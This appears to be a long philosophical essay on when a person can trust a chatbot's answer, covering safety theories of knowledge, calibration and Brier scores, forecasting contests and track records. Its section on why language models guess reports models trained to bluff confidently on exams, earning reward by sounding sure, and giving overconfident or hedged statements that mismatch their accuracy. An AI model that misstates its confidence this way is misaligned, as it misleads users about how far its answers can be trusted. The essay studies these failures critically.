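- Knowledge might require a belief to be true in most close possibilities, not in all of them. A good sampler would pass, but so would the belief that a lottery ticket has lost. People could also know two facts separately without being able to know both together.
- Closeness might depend on the particular person and belief, so that strangers' marbles don't matter. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call a version of this a serious option. It too would probably mean that someone can know each of many facts without being able to know them all together. On this view, too, a good enough sampler could pass.
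- There might be no systematic connection between chance and closeness. But then something could be very likely to happen without being something that could easily happen. The odds of a bad draw would no longer show whether an answer was safe.

Randomness alone doesn't disqualify a good sampler on any of these views. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Timothy Williamson, whose theory of knowledge prompted their paper, agreed that some of the central difficulties arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge. These difficulties are not specific to chatbots.

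Pritchard could reply that he measures closeness by how little would have to change, not by probability. But the same measure would count against the scale, whose reading depends on the movement of a few electrons. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) argues that all current safety theories face a version of this problem, because they cannot easily exclude beliefs about lottery tickets without also excluding ordinary knowledge about what usually happens.

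### Lotteries nobody could easily win

The lottery is Pritchard's best evidence that a belief can be very probable and still fall short of knowledge because it could easily have been false. Two recent papers accept that the ticket-holder doesn't know the ticket will lose, but dispute the reason.

Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, imagines an Intergalactic Lottery held once every five thousand years. Each ticket has one digit for every planet in a federation, and each planet chooses its winning digit by a huge, slow process. One planet, for example, grows fungus on platforms until a patch happens to look like a numeral. Annie correctly believes, because of the odds, that her ticket has lost. Every digit on it differs from the winning one, so for her to have won, every planet's history would have to have gone differently over thousands of years. Her belief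 could not easily have been false, yet she seems no more to know that her ticket lost than someone with an ordinary lottery ticket does.

*Solving the Lottery Problem* (Zhao 2026) gives a more relevant example. Jimmy buys a lottery ticket and believes it will lose because the odds against it are 100,000 to one. He doesn't know that the company has run out of money and plans to announce an unsold ticket as the winner. His belief is safe because he could hardly win, but it seems wrong to say that a trick he doesn't know about gives him knowledge.

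These cases weaken the lottery as evidence that knowledge requires safety, but they don't rule out that requirement, since knowledge might require both safety and something else. If Annie and Jimmy lack knowledge even though error is remote, then the closeness of error is probably not what deprives the ordinary ticket-holder of knowledge either. Zhao prefers the view that someone knows a fact only if the fact itself helps explain why they believe it. The newspaper's reader believes the ticket lost because it did lose and the paper reported the draw, whereas Jimmy would have held his belief whatever the company had done.

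On Zhao's preferred view, sampling need not prevent knowledge. A prime number passes the Miller–Rabin test because it is prime, even though the program tests it using randomly chosen numbers. Whether the woman can know the date depends on whether the station's closure in 1964 helps explain why the chatbot answered "1964".

The lottery is an even weaker argument against justified belief. *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2018) asked people about Harry, who has missed the results but knows that his ticket had a one in 14 million chance of winning. About 83 percent said he was justified in believing it had lost. Earlier studies by John Turri and Ori Friedman found a similar majority, although about 90 percent of their participants denied that such a person knows the ticket lost. Surveys cannot settle what justification is, and some philosophers, including Smith, think most people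 are wrong about this. But a critic who relies on common sense about lottery tickets to argue that the woman doesn't know the date should accept that, by the same common sense, she is justified in believing it.

### The reserve parachute

Pritchard's own reserve parachute example is another problem for the view that randomness makes a source unsafe, because the reserve can fail too. If each chute fails on 1 percent of jumps and the failures are independent, both fail on one jump in 10,000. Adding a second fallible chute therefore makes an unsafe outcome safe.

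A reserve parachute makes a jump safer even though it can also fail, and a fallible check ought to make answers safer in the same way. Someone could ask the system for a second answer, or check the first against another source that is also sometimes wrong. Pritchard partly agrees, since he accepts answers that people have checked, and the sources they check against, such as newspaper archives, can be wrong too.

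But the second part has to fail for different reasons. A reserve parachute with the same design flaw as the main one might open badly in the same conditions, and the true risk could be much nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000. Five answers from one chatbot are like five parachutes from the same faulty batch. The extra answers protect against errors that occur in one answer at a time, but not against a flaw they all share.

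A skydiver can also see that the main chute has failed and pull the reserve, but a false date looks just like a true one, so the woman can't tell from the answer when she needs the archive. She would have to check the archive every time the date mattered, or at least whenever repeated answers disagreed.

Pritchard's best reply is that he objects to a system's indifference to truth, not to its randomness. Taking the majority of five answers from an indifferent system shows what the system tends to produce, but doesn't connect it any more closely to the facts.

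This reply is good, but it concedes the point about sampling, and it applies to some answers much more than others. If a large city terminal had closed a year later than it did, newspapers, timetables and histories would all have given the later year, and a model trained on them would very probably have learned it. Its answer depends on the fact through those texts, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, even if nothing in the system cares about either. For an unimportant village station, the model may have had hardly any text to learn from. The chatbot may then produce a year that merely suits a small rural line, and it would have produced the same year if the station had closed at another time. Pritchard's description fits that case very well. The woman's question falls somewhere between the two cases, and she can't tell from the answer where it falls.

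### The same answer tomorrow

Some critics want to remove the randomness for a different reason. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that decisions about insurance reserves, bank capital or network security need "the same answer tomorrow". They call a system reproducible if the same version, given the same input and settings, always gives the same output. Their paper comes partly from a company, Duo Dimensio, and promotes a rival kind of model, but the demand for reproducibility is common.

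Developers can often meet this demand without removing the sampling. A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Suppose a company fixes the seed, and the first number in the sequence happens to be 0.90. In the toy example, that number yields "1965", so everyone who asks about the station in those words will now get 1965. Fixing the seed makes the answer repeatable but doesn't change its chance of being right.

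Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, observed something similar in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of adding one word at a time. Repeated runs with the same random numbers matched exactly. Changing only the random seed changed some answers on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, but none on a set of programming problems.

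They also found that settings with nearly the same overall score could give different answers to the same question. One question was about what is likely where winds blow from the ocean to the shore. The right answer was heavier rainfall, but the model chose frequent hurricanes with one way of storing numbers and cold temperatures with two others. A company that fixed any of these settings would have made the system's answer to this question repeatable but still wrong.

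Fixing the seed can hide a problem too. Someone who asks the chatbot three times and gets three different years has learned that the date is doubtful. If the company has fixed the seed, that person gets the same year three times and may take the repetition as confirmation.

Repeatability is still useful. An engineer who wants to know why a system gave a bad answer needs to reproduce that answer, and can then change one thing at a time until it goes away. An auditor can check that a figure in a report came from the system the bank says it used. Vandeventer and colleagues point out that guidance for US banks calls for enough documentation that an outsider could replicate a model's results. Repeatability also means that two people with identical insurance claims will get identical decisions, which seems fairer even when the decision is wrong.

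For many of these purposes, a good record matters more than a fixed seed. The expert in *In re Weber* could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, so the court could not have repeated his query even on a system with no randomness. If he had saved the question, the answer and the program version, the court could have examined what he did, but it would still have had to work out the sum to check whether his damages figure was right.

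## What a calibrated probability entitles a listener to believe

When the chatbot tells the woman with the family letters that it is 90% sure the station closed in 1964, she has to work out whether that figure is reliable and how confident it entitles her to be about the date.

### When 90 percent means 90 percent

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has an exact definition. Let Y be 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let X be the probability that the source gives the claim. The source is calibrated over a class of claims if, for every value x that it gives,

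P(Y = 1 | X = x) = x.

The bar means "given that". So if a system is calibrated, 70% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 70% are true, 20% of the claims to which it assigns 20% are true, and so on.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster to illustrate a much weaker requirement, that the forecaster's average prediction match the overall share of rainy days. If it rains on half of all days in a town, a forecaster who gives 20% before every wet day and 80% before every dry one meets this requirement, because her average prediction is 50%. But anyone who carried an umbrella only when the forecast was high would get wet every time it rained. She does not satisfy the formula, because it never rains on the days she gives 80%.

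To check a chatbot, a tester can ask it questions with known answers and request a percentage with each. The figures below are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 150 | 105 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 250 | 200 | 80% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated source lie on the diagonal. All three points here fall below it, so the chatbot is overconfident. Expected calibration error is the average vertical gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the share of answers at each point: 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 11.5 percentage points.

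Real systems also give numbers like 83% and 84%, so testers usually group answers into bins, such as everything from 80% to 100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel out. Suppose a chatbot gives 82% to 50 answers that are all right, and 98% to 50 answers of which 40 are right. The average confidence and the share of correct answers are both 90%, so the bin shows no error, although the chatbot's confidence was 18 points too low for the first group and 18 points too high for the second. A low calibration error therefore means little unless the listener knows how the tester chose the bins.

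### Calibrated and useless

Suppose half of a large set of claims are true. A source that gives every claim a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a listener tell which claims are true. A source that gives some claims 90% and the rest 10% is also perfectly calibrated if the claims in each group turn out true at those rates, and it helps the listener a great deal in telling the true claims from the false ones.

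The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, separates the two. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. The source that always gives 50% is off by 0.5 every time, so it scores 0.25. The other source is off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 once in ten, so it scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

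In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to split the score:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

Computing the parts starts with grouping the claims by the probability the source gave them. Calibration error here is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that are true, averaged over all the claims. Resolution measures how well a source's probabilities separate true claims from false ones. It is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of true claims. It depends only on the claims, so it is the same for every source that assesses the same set.

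| Probabilities the source gives | Share true at each | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 99% or 1% | 90% or 10% | 0.008 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.098 |
| 10% or 90% | 90% or 10% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The overconfident source in the third row is miscalibrated but still far more useful than the source that always gives 50%. A listener who knows that the claims it rates at 99% are true 90% of the time can correct its numbers, and the corrected numbers score 0.09. Even the source in the last row, which has everything backwards, becomes excellent once a listener knows to reverse it. Developers routinely make this kind of correction by recording how often a system is right at each level of confidence and replacing its numbers with the recorded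 rates. No correction can make the source that always gives 50% useful, because it gives every claim the same probability.

### From the source's number to one's own

The simplest rule for using a source's probability is to adopt it. If π stands for the listener's probabilities and P for the source's, the rule for a claim q is

π(q | P(q) = x) = x.

Under a Reflection principle, a listener who learns that the source's probability for a claim is x should make her own probability x. In an example from *Evidence*, someone learns that her evidence makes it rational to be 0.7 confident that a plane is safe. The natural conclusion is that she should then be 0.7 confident. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) uses the name for rules of this form, including one that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1988.

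Calibration concerns frequencies over many claims, while the rule concerns one person's probability for one claim, so the rule applies to a calibrated source only if two further conditions hold. First, the listener needs good reason to think the source is calibrated on claims of this kind, because a calibrated chatbot that nobody has checked gives her no more to go on than an uncalibrated one. Second, she must know nothing relevant to her claim's truth that sets it apart from the others given the same probability. If 900 of 1,000 dates marked 90% are right, and the woman knows of no such difference between hers and the rest, then 0.9 is the sensible probability for her to adopt.

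Other evidence can make it unwarranted to adopt a known probability as one's own. A dated ticket in the same folder as the letter would do so, and *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) discusses how this can happen even in mundane cases where nobody would expect it.

A listener can also defer to an expert without adopting the expert's exact probability. Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's probabilities instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a rule they call Total Trust: for any quantity, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, one's own estimate should be at least t. For example, a listener who learns that the expert's probability for a claim is at least 80% should then give the claim a probability of at least 80%.

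Suppose a source is underconfident. Claims it puts at 80% are true 90% of the time, and claims it puts at 20% are true 10% of the time. A listener who would otherwise put every claim at 50% can expect to do at least as well on any bet about a claim by letting the source's probability decide whether she takes it, so in this sense she trusts the source. But if she knows how often its claims are true, she should put a claim at 90% when the source puts it at 80%, rather than copy the source's number.

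Overconfidence is worse. Suppose a source gives 99% to claims that are true 90% of the time, and a bet wins £1 if one of these claims is true and loses £50 if it is false. Someone who relied on the source's probability would accept the bet, expecting to gain 49p on average, but would actually lose £4.10 on average. A listener at 50% would refuse. She would be wrong to let the source make that decision for her, even though its Brier score of 0.098 is much better than her 0.25.

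Dorst and colleagues prove that someone totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when they expect the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a more direct proof that covers all quantities at once. The Brier score is only one reasonable measure of accuracy, and others penalize confident errors much more heavily. A company that advertises its system's low Brier score has therefore not shown that customers should let the system take long-odds gambles for them.

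Their main reason for replacing Reflection was different. In its full form, the rule requires people to adopt all of an expert's opinions, which is impossible when the expert is modest, meaning unsure of being the one to defer to. For example, suppose that Dr Lee is the best-informed person in the room, and try to adopt all her opinions under that supposition. You would have to be certain that she is the best informed, but she is only 70 percent sure of it, so your opinions cannot all match hers.

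A popular repair tells people to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she were told she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this permits deference to an "expert" who is known to always favour the wrong one of two possibilities. Total Trust rules out that expert and still allows modest ones. This matters in practice because a system that gives 90% and adds that its percentages may be unreliable is modest too.

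### Right on average

Suppose a chatbot assigns 90 percent confidence to each of 1,000 answers, and 900 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated at that level. But 800 of the questions were about common subjects, and it got 780 of those right, or 97.5 percent. The other 200 were about rare subjects, and it got 120 right, or 60 percent.

The woman can see that the closure of a village station is a rare subject. Her answer therefore differs in a relevant way from most of the others, and the 90% no longer entitles her to 0.9. If she knows the figures, her probability for 1964 should be 0.6. If she knows only that the chatbot does worse on obscure questions, her probability should be below 0.9, though she cannot say how far below. Someone who could not tell whether their question was obscure would still be right to adopt 0.9, so the same stated probability can entitle two people to different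 degrees of belief.

The pattern is realistic. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that language models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training text. Researchers often cannot check answers about rare specialist terms because there may be no reliable reference, so the benchmark asks about invented concepts, for which no true information exists. *PhantomBench* found that models behave towards these much as they do towards rare concepts.

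One remedy is to demand calibration within groups as well as overall. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced a strong version, multicalibration. It starts from a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires that for every group g and every value x that the source gives,

P(Y = 1 | X = x, claim in g) = x.

A question about a station could belong to the groups "transport", "before 1970" and "places with under 500 people" at once, and answers given with 90% confidence would have to be correct 90% of the time in each group.

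Their method uses a program that looks for a group and a stated probability where the share of true claims differs from that probability by more than a set tolerance, changes the probability to match that share, and repeats the search. In the example, it would move the rare answers from 0.9 to 0.6 and the common ones from 0.9 to 0.975. Each move lowers the average squared error, or Brier score, by the share of claims moved times the square of the distance, here 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018 and 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0045. The score for these answers falls from 0.09 to 0.0675. Because the score cannot go below zero, the program must eventually stop if it ignores tiny groups and tiny gaps.

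With group calibration, the listener no longer has to know how well the chatbot does on obscure subjects. But it protects her only for the groups on the list. If the list includes "transport" but no group for the size of the place, the 90% she is given can still be too high. Choosing the list also raises the generality problem again, since a group narrow enough to contain only her own claim would be useless.

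### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors to the two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a huge body of text. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that any such model can also be used as a classifier, which counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold and as an error otherwise. The paper proves that, roughly, the model generates errors at no less than twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges statements. The classifier can become very accurate for facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never or barely seen a person's birthday cannot tell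 the right date from the other 364.

Researchers can estimate how often a language model will get facts wrong by using an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors.

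The first stage of training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, and a model that matches those frequencies will produce a date about as often as people write one. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list of facts, but it would then match the text badly. A model that is calibrated at this stage will therefore make some errors. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer.

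The second stage could teach a model to say "I don't know", but developers mostly test their models with exams that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best guess at a date has a 30 percent chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores none. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that WildBench's rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with small fabrications. The paper adds that the people who rate answers for reinforcement learning often prefer confident ones to hedged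 ones, so a model can earn reward by sounding sure.

Figures that OpenAI published with the 2025 paper show how much this kind of scoring leaves out. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and declined 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and declined 52 percent. The older model was slightly more accurate overall, but someone who believed every answer it gave would have been right about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly half the time for the newer model.

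Kalai and colleagues want exams to state a confidence target, t, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would then gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70 percent sure would lose 0.2 on average and do better to decline. If the model followed this rule and judged its own confidence well, a listener could infer that any answer it gave had at least a 75 percent chance of being right.

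In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) analysed the output of five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44 percent. Across conditions, the models' use of strengthening and weakening phrases ranged from perfectly matching correctness to the reverse, where a hedged answer was more likely to be right than a confident one. They also describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, which gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67 percent of the time, hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer.

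### Confidence without asking for it

The percentages a model states can be unreliable, so researchers have looked for other measures of its confidence, most often how far its repeated answers agree. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published one such method, called semantic entropy, in *Nature*. A program draws several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same, so that "It closed in 1964" and "1964 was its last year" fall into one group. It then adds up −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. If nine answers in ten give 1964 and one gives 1965, the result is about 0.33. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five years, it is about 1.61, which suggests the model is making the date up.

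Like majority voting, the method cannot detect a systematic error. A chatbot that repeats the same wrong year every time scores zero, the most reassuring value. The score is also not a probability, so the woman cannot use it to decide how confident to be until someone records how often answers with a score near 0.33 are right. Recalibrating a stated percentage requires the same work.

Jannik Kossen and colleagues later trained small classifiers, known as probes, to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer, so the model doesn't have to generate ten. Vardi and Sedoc instead keep the repeated draws and add tests. They reorder the options, swap in equivalent wording, and narrow or broaden the situation, then rate a recommendation by how well it holds up. On 100 questions with two options each, recommendations with higher ratings drew more agreement from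 independent people. This held for all seven models they tried and was statistically significant for six, though agreement among people is only a proxy for truth.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) examined the internals of 16 open-weight models using true statements, false statements, and statements with made-up names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no basis for judging. Earlier probes sorted every statement into true or false, so they had to label the invented ones as one or the other, and often did so confidently. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that the models have a distinct internal signal for "neither".

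That is encouraging for abstention, since it suggests that a model that makes up a date may have an internal signal that the date is unsupported. But they also warn against reading a probe's score as a degree of belief. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is weak, and rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 does not calibrate them.

### Does the number express a degree of belief?

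When a friend says she is 90 percent sure, she is reporting her credence, or degree of confidence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether language models have credences at all. They think it plausible that models do but find the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt all three methods researchers use to measure credences.

Keeling and Street object that a stated percentage cannot directly reveal a model's credence, because the program draws it at random from several the model might have produced. This seems too strong as a complaint about evidence. People's reports vary too, and if a hundred repeated answers nearly all fall between 93% and 97%, any one of them is a good guide to the rest. They allow that such a cluster could plausibly support an inference to a credence.

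They point out that the user's settings can change how much repeated answers agree. Lowering the temperature increases agreement without changing anything the model has learned. They think the most defensible setting is a temperature of 1, usually the one used in training, with no possible words excluded. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the spread of answers should reveal a credence.

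The remaining measure is the probability the model gives to the word "Yes" when asked whether a claim is true. "Sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, so one would have to add their probabilities. One could leave out the probability that goes to irrelevant words. But "probably" and "perhaps" are neither irrelevant nor a plain yes, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70 percent chance of "Yes" with a 12 percent chance of "probably". Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changes the numbers.

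These are serious problems for anyone who wants to know whether a model is honest about its own state. They matter much less to the woman because, as Keeling and Street note, it makes no difference whether the numbers reflect credences if the aim is only to get calibrated probabilities. A model could even be calibrated purely by imitating a well-calibrated person. Imitation might fail where the model has nobody suitable to imitate, but testers can check for this by measuring calibration on new questions.

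### Hearing the number

A calibrated system can still mislead if its developers and users understand its words differently. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. People also take the same word to mean a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are severe. Percentages are more precise, but people often read 65 percent as a rounded figure, while 52 percent implies an exactness that the system may have no grounds for.

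In experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read a language model's answers to questions and estimate how likely each was to be right. When the answers came with the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's internal confidence was therefore a useful guide to its accuracy, but its usual wording did not convey that confidence accurately.

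### Forecasts that events can check

Forecasting contests avoid many of these difficulties. Each forecaster gives a probability before the answer exists, and the outcome later shows who was closer. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run contests between AI systems and its best human forecasters since 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in the latest contest a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time.

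For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates the gap in points as 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. A gap of 0.26 means that the professionals' probabilities for the real outcomes were typically about a quarter of one percent higher than the bots', for example 70.2% against 70%. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points, which means the bots typically gave the real outcome a probability about 18 percent lower. By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to 1.25.

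Despite the tie, professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals. A listener therefore gains from knowing which bots are good.

Other contests have had similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and a bot was in the lead.

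A score of this kind rewards calibration and resolution together, so a tie with the professionals doesn't show that the bots are calibrated. The bots might be better at separating likely events from unlikely ones but overconfident in the probabilities they give. A listener who wants to adopt a bot's 80% as her own probability needs its reliability diagram as well as its rank.

She would also need to ask what the bot adds to the information she already has. On some ForecastBench questions, the forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome and the price works as a probability. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. On that evidence, someone who can look up the market price has little reason to replace it with the number a program gives after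 seeing the same price.

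## How far a track record supports the next answer

Forecasters build up a track record because events regularly show whether their predictions were right. The woman with the family letters has to compile one for her chatbot herself. Suppose she asks it about twenty stations whose closing dates she can look up, and it gets all twenty right. She would like to conclude that it is probably right about the village station too.

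To get there, she has to infer the chatbot's error rate on some larger class of questions from the twenty answers, then apply that rate to the next question. She can estimate the rate statistically if the twenty stations are a fair sample of the class and the errors are independent. The second step depends on whether her question belongs to that class, whether anything marks it as harder than the others, and whether the chatbot has changed since she tested it.

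### What a clean run rules out

If a source's error rate is p, its chance of answering n independent questions without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. So 300 checks without an error support, at 95 percent confidence, an error rate below about 1 percent, because a source with a higher error rate would produce such a run less than one time in twenty.

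The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit on the error rate at roughly 3 ÷ n after n checks with no errors.

| Checks, all correct | Error rates they rule out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | above 14% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | above 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The woman's perfect score is therefore consistent with a chatbot that gets one station in eight wrong. To support a claim of one error in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 checks without a mistake, or about 47,000 with one mistake.

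The 95 percent describes how often the test would mislead, not the probability that the next answer is right, which also depends on what the woman had reason to think beforehand. If she began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, the probability after n right answers and no wrong ones would be (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), by a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. After twenty right answers, that is 21/22, or about 95 percent. But she knows that chatbots invent facts about obscure places, so her starting estimate should be lower, which would also lower the result.

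Checks that aren't independent provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks. Suppose someone tests a chatbot on the dates of 300 stations on 30 branch lines, and the chatbot learned each line's dates from a single source. In the worst case, its answers for each line are all right or all wrong. The 300 checks then provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

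### Which past questions resemble this one

Every question belongs to many classes. The woman's question is about a railway station, a small village and an event that hardly anyone wrote about, and the chatbot may have a different error rate on each. Choosing which class to use is the reference class problem, a statistical relative of the generality problem. Narrowing the class makes the past cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Suppose the chatbot answered correctly about 300 stations, only 15 of them village halts. Counting all 300 gives an upper limit of 1 percent on the error rate, but mostly for stations unlike hers, while counting only the 15 gives a limit of 18 percent.

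Magnus thinks that testing a chatbot on what one already knows gives little evidence of its reliability on what one doesn't know. Chatbots are often less reliable on subjects the reader doesn't know, for a reason Magnus doesn't give. People mostly know about things that others have written about, and language models do best on those things too. The woman could check her twenty stations only because somebody had published their dates, and she is asking about the village station because she found nothing in print. The same lack of published material limits the chatbot, so it could be right about all twenty well-documented stations and still have a very high error rate on poorly documented ones.

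Magnus is right about the way people usually spot-check, but she can avoid the problem by choosing a better sample. Suppose the archive of a neighbouring county holds the closure notice for every halt, however small. She could pick twenty halts at random and ask about each in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, as they did in his example. She would learn a good deal about how well the chatbot knows obscure halts. Twenty wrong answers would plainly be a reason to doubt the twenty-first, so a record on one set of questions can be evidence about the next.

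### Why a good score may not carry over

A fair sample can still mislead if conditions change. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a sepsis detection model that was already in use when an independent test gave it an area under the curve of 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of AI that reads breast X-rays and found an average of about 0.89. But a new programme's result would probably fall between 0.73 and 0.96, and neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread. The review concluded that a new programme can't rely on the average and has to test the system on its own patients.

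Two models can also score equally well on the same test and behave differently in use. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification. They trained the same kind of model several times, changing only the random numbers that training started from. The models scored almost the same on the usual test but performed differently under new conditions, for example on eye photographs taken with a type of camera that the training pictures didn't include. Developers couldn't have predicted from the usual test how a given model would do under those conditions.

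In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) measured how much test scores vary by running 186 experiments on image classifiers and forecasting models, each 100 times with different random seeds. Average score did not predict how consistent the runs were for the image classifiers and predicted it only moderately for the forecasting models, which also produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs. The paper also cites a study by Pham and colleagues in which differences in hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent and accuracy on a single category by up to 52.4 percent. Two systems with nearly identical overall scores could therefore differ greatly in accuracy on the category a user's question falls in.

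Leaked test questions also inflate a track record, because a model can score well by reproducing answers that appeared in its training text. Suppose a model would get 70 percent of new questions right but has memorized the answers to half the test. It will score 85 percent on the test and still get only 70 percent of new questions right. Developers rarely publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't check for leaks. They do better to write new questions or, like Metaculus, to ask about events that haven't happened yet.

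The provider may also change the model after someone has tested it, which is why Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets." When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, its developer may have improved it generally or may only have blocked that one answer, so checking for the famous mistake is a poor test of general improvement. An old record still has some value after an update, but how much depends on how much the developer changed, which users seldom know. The woman would do well to repeat some of her checks.

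### Sources that mark their own work

A track record also needs something other than the source to settle which answers were right. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and so counts the reading as correct. After doing this many times without checking the tank in any other way, she concludes from the unbroken run of successes that the gauge is reliable.

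If the gauge is reliable, a reliabilist seems to have no grounds to object to any of her steps. Her beliefs about the tank come from a reliable gauge, her beliefs about the reading come from good eyesight, and she generalises from many cases. Yet she has learned nothing about the gauge's reliability, because a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record. Vogel raised this as an objection to reliabilism, and it is now known as the bootstrapping problem. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that it threatens any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable. Philosophers still disagree about which step to reject, but hardly anyone defends the procedure as a way to test a gauge.

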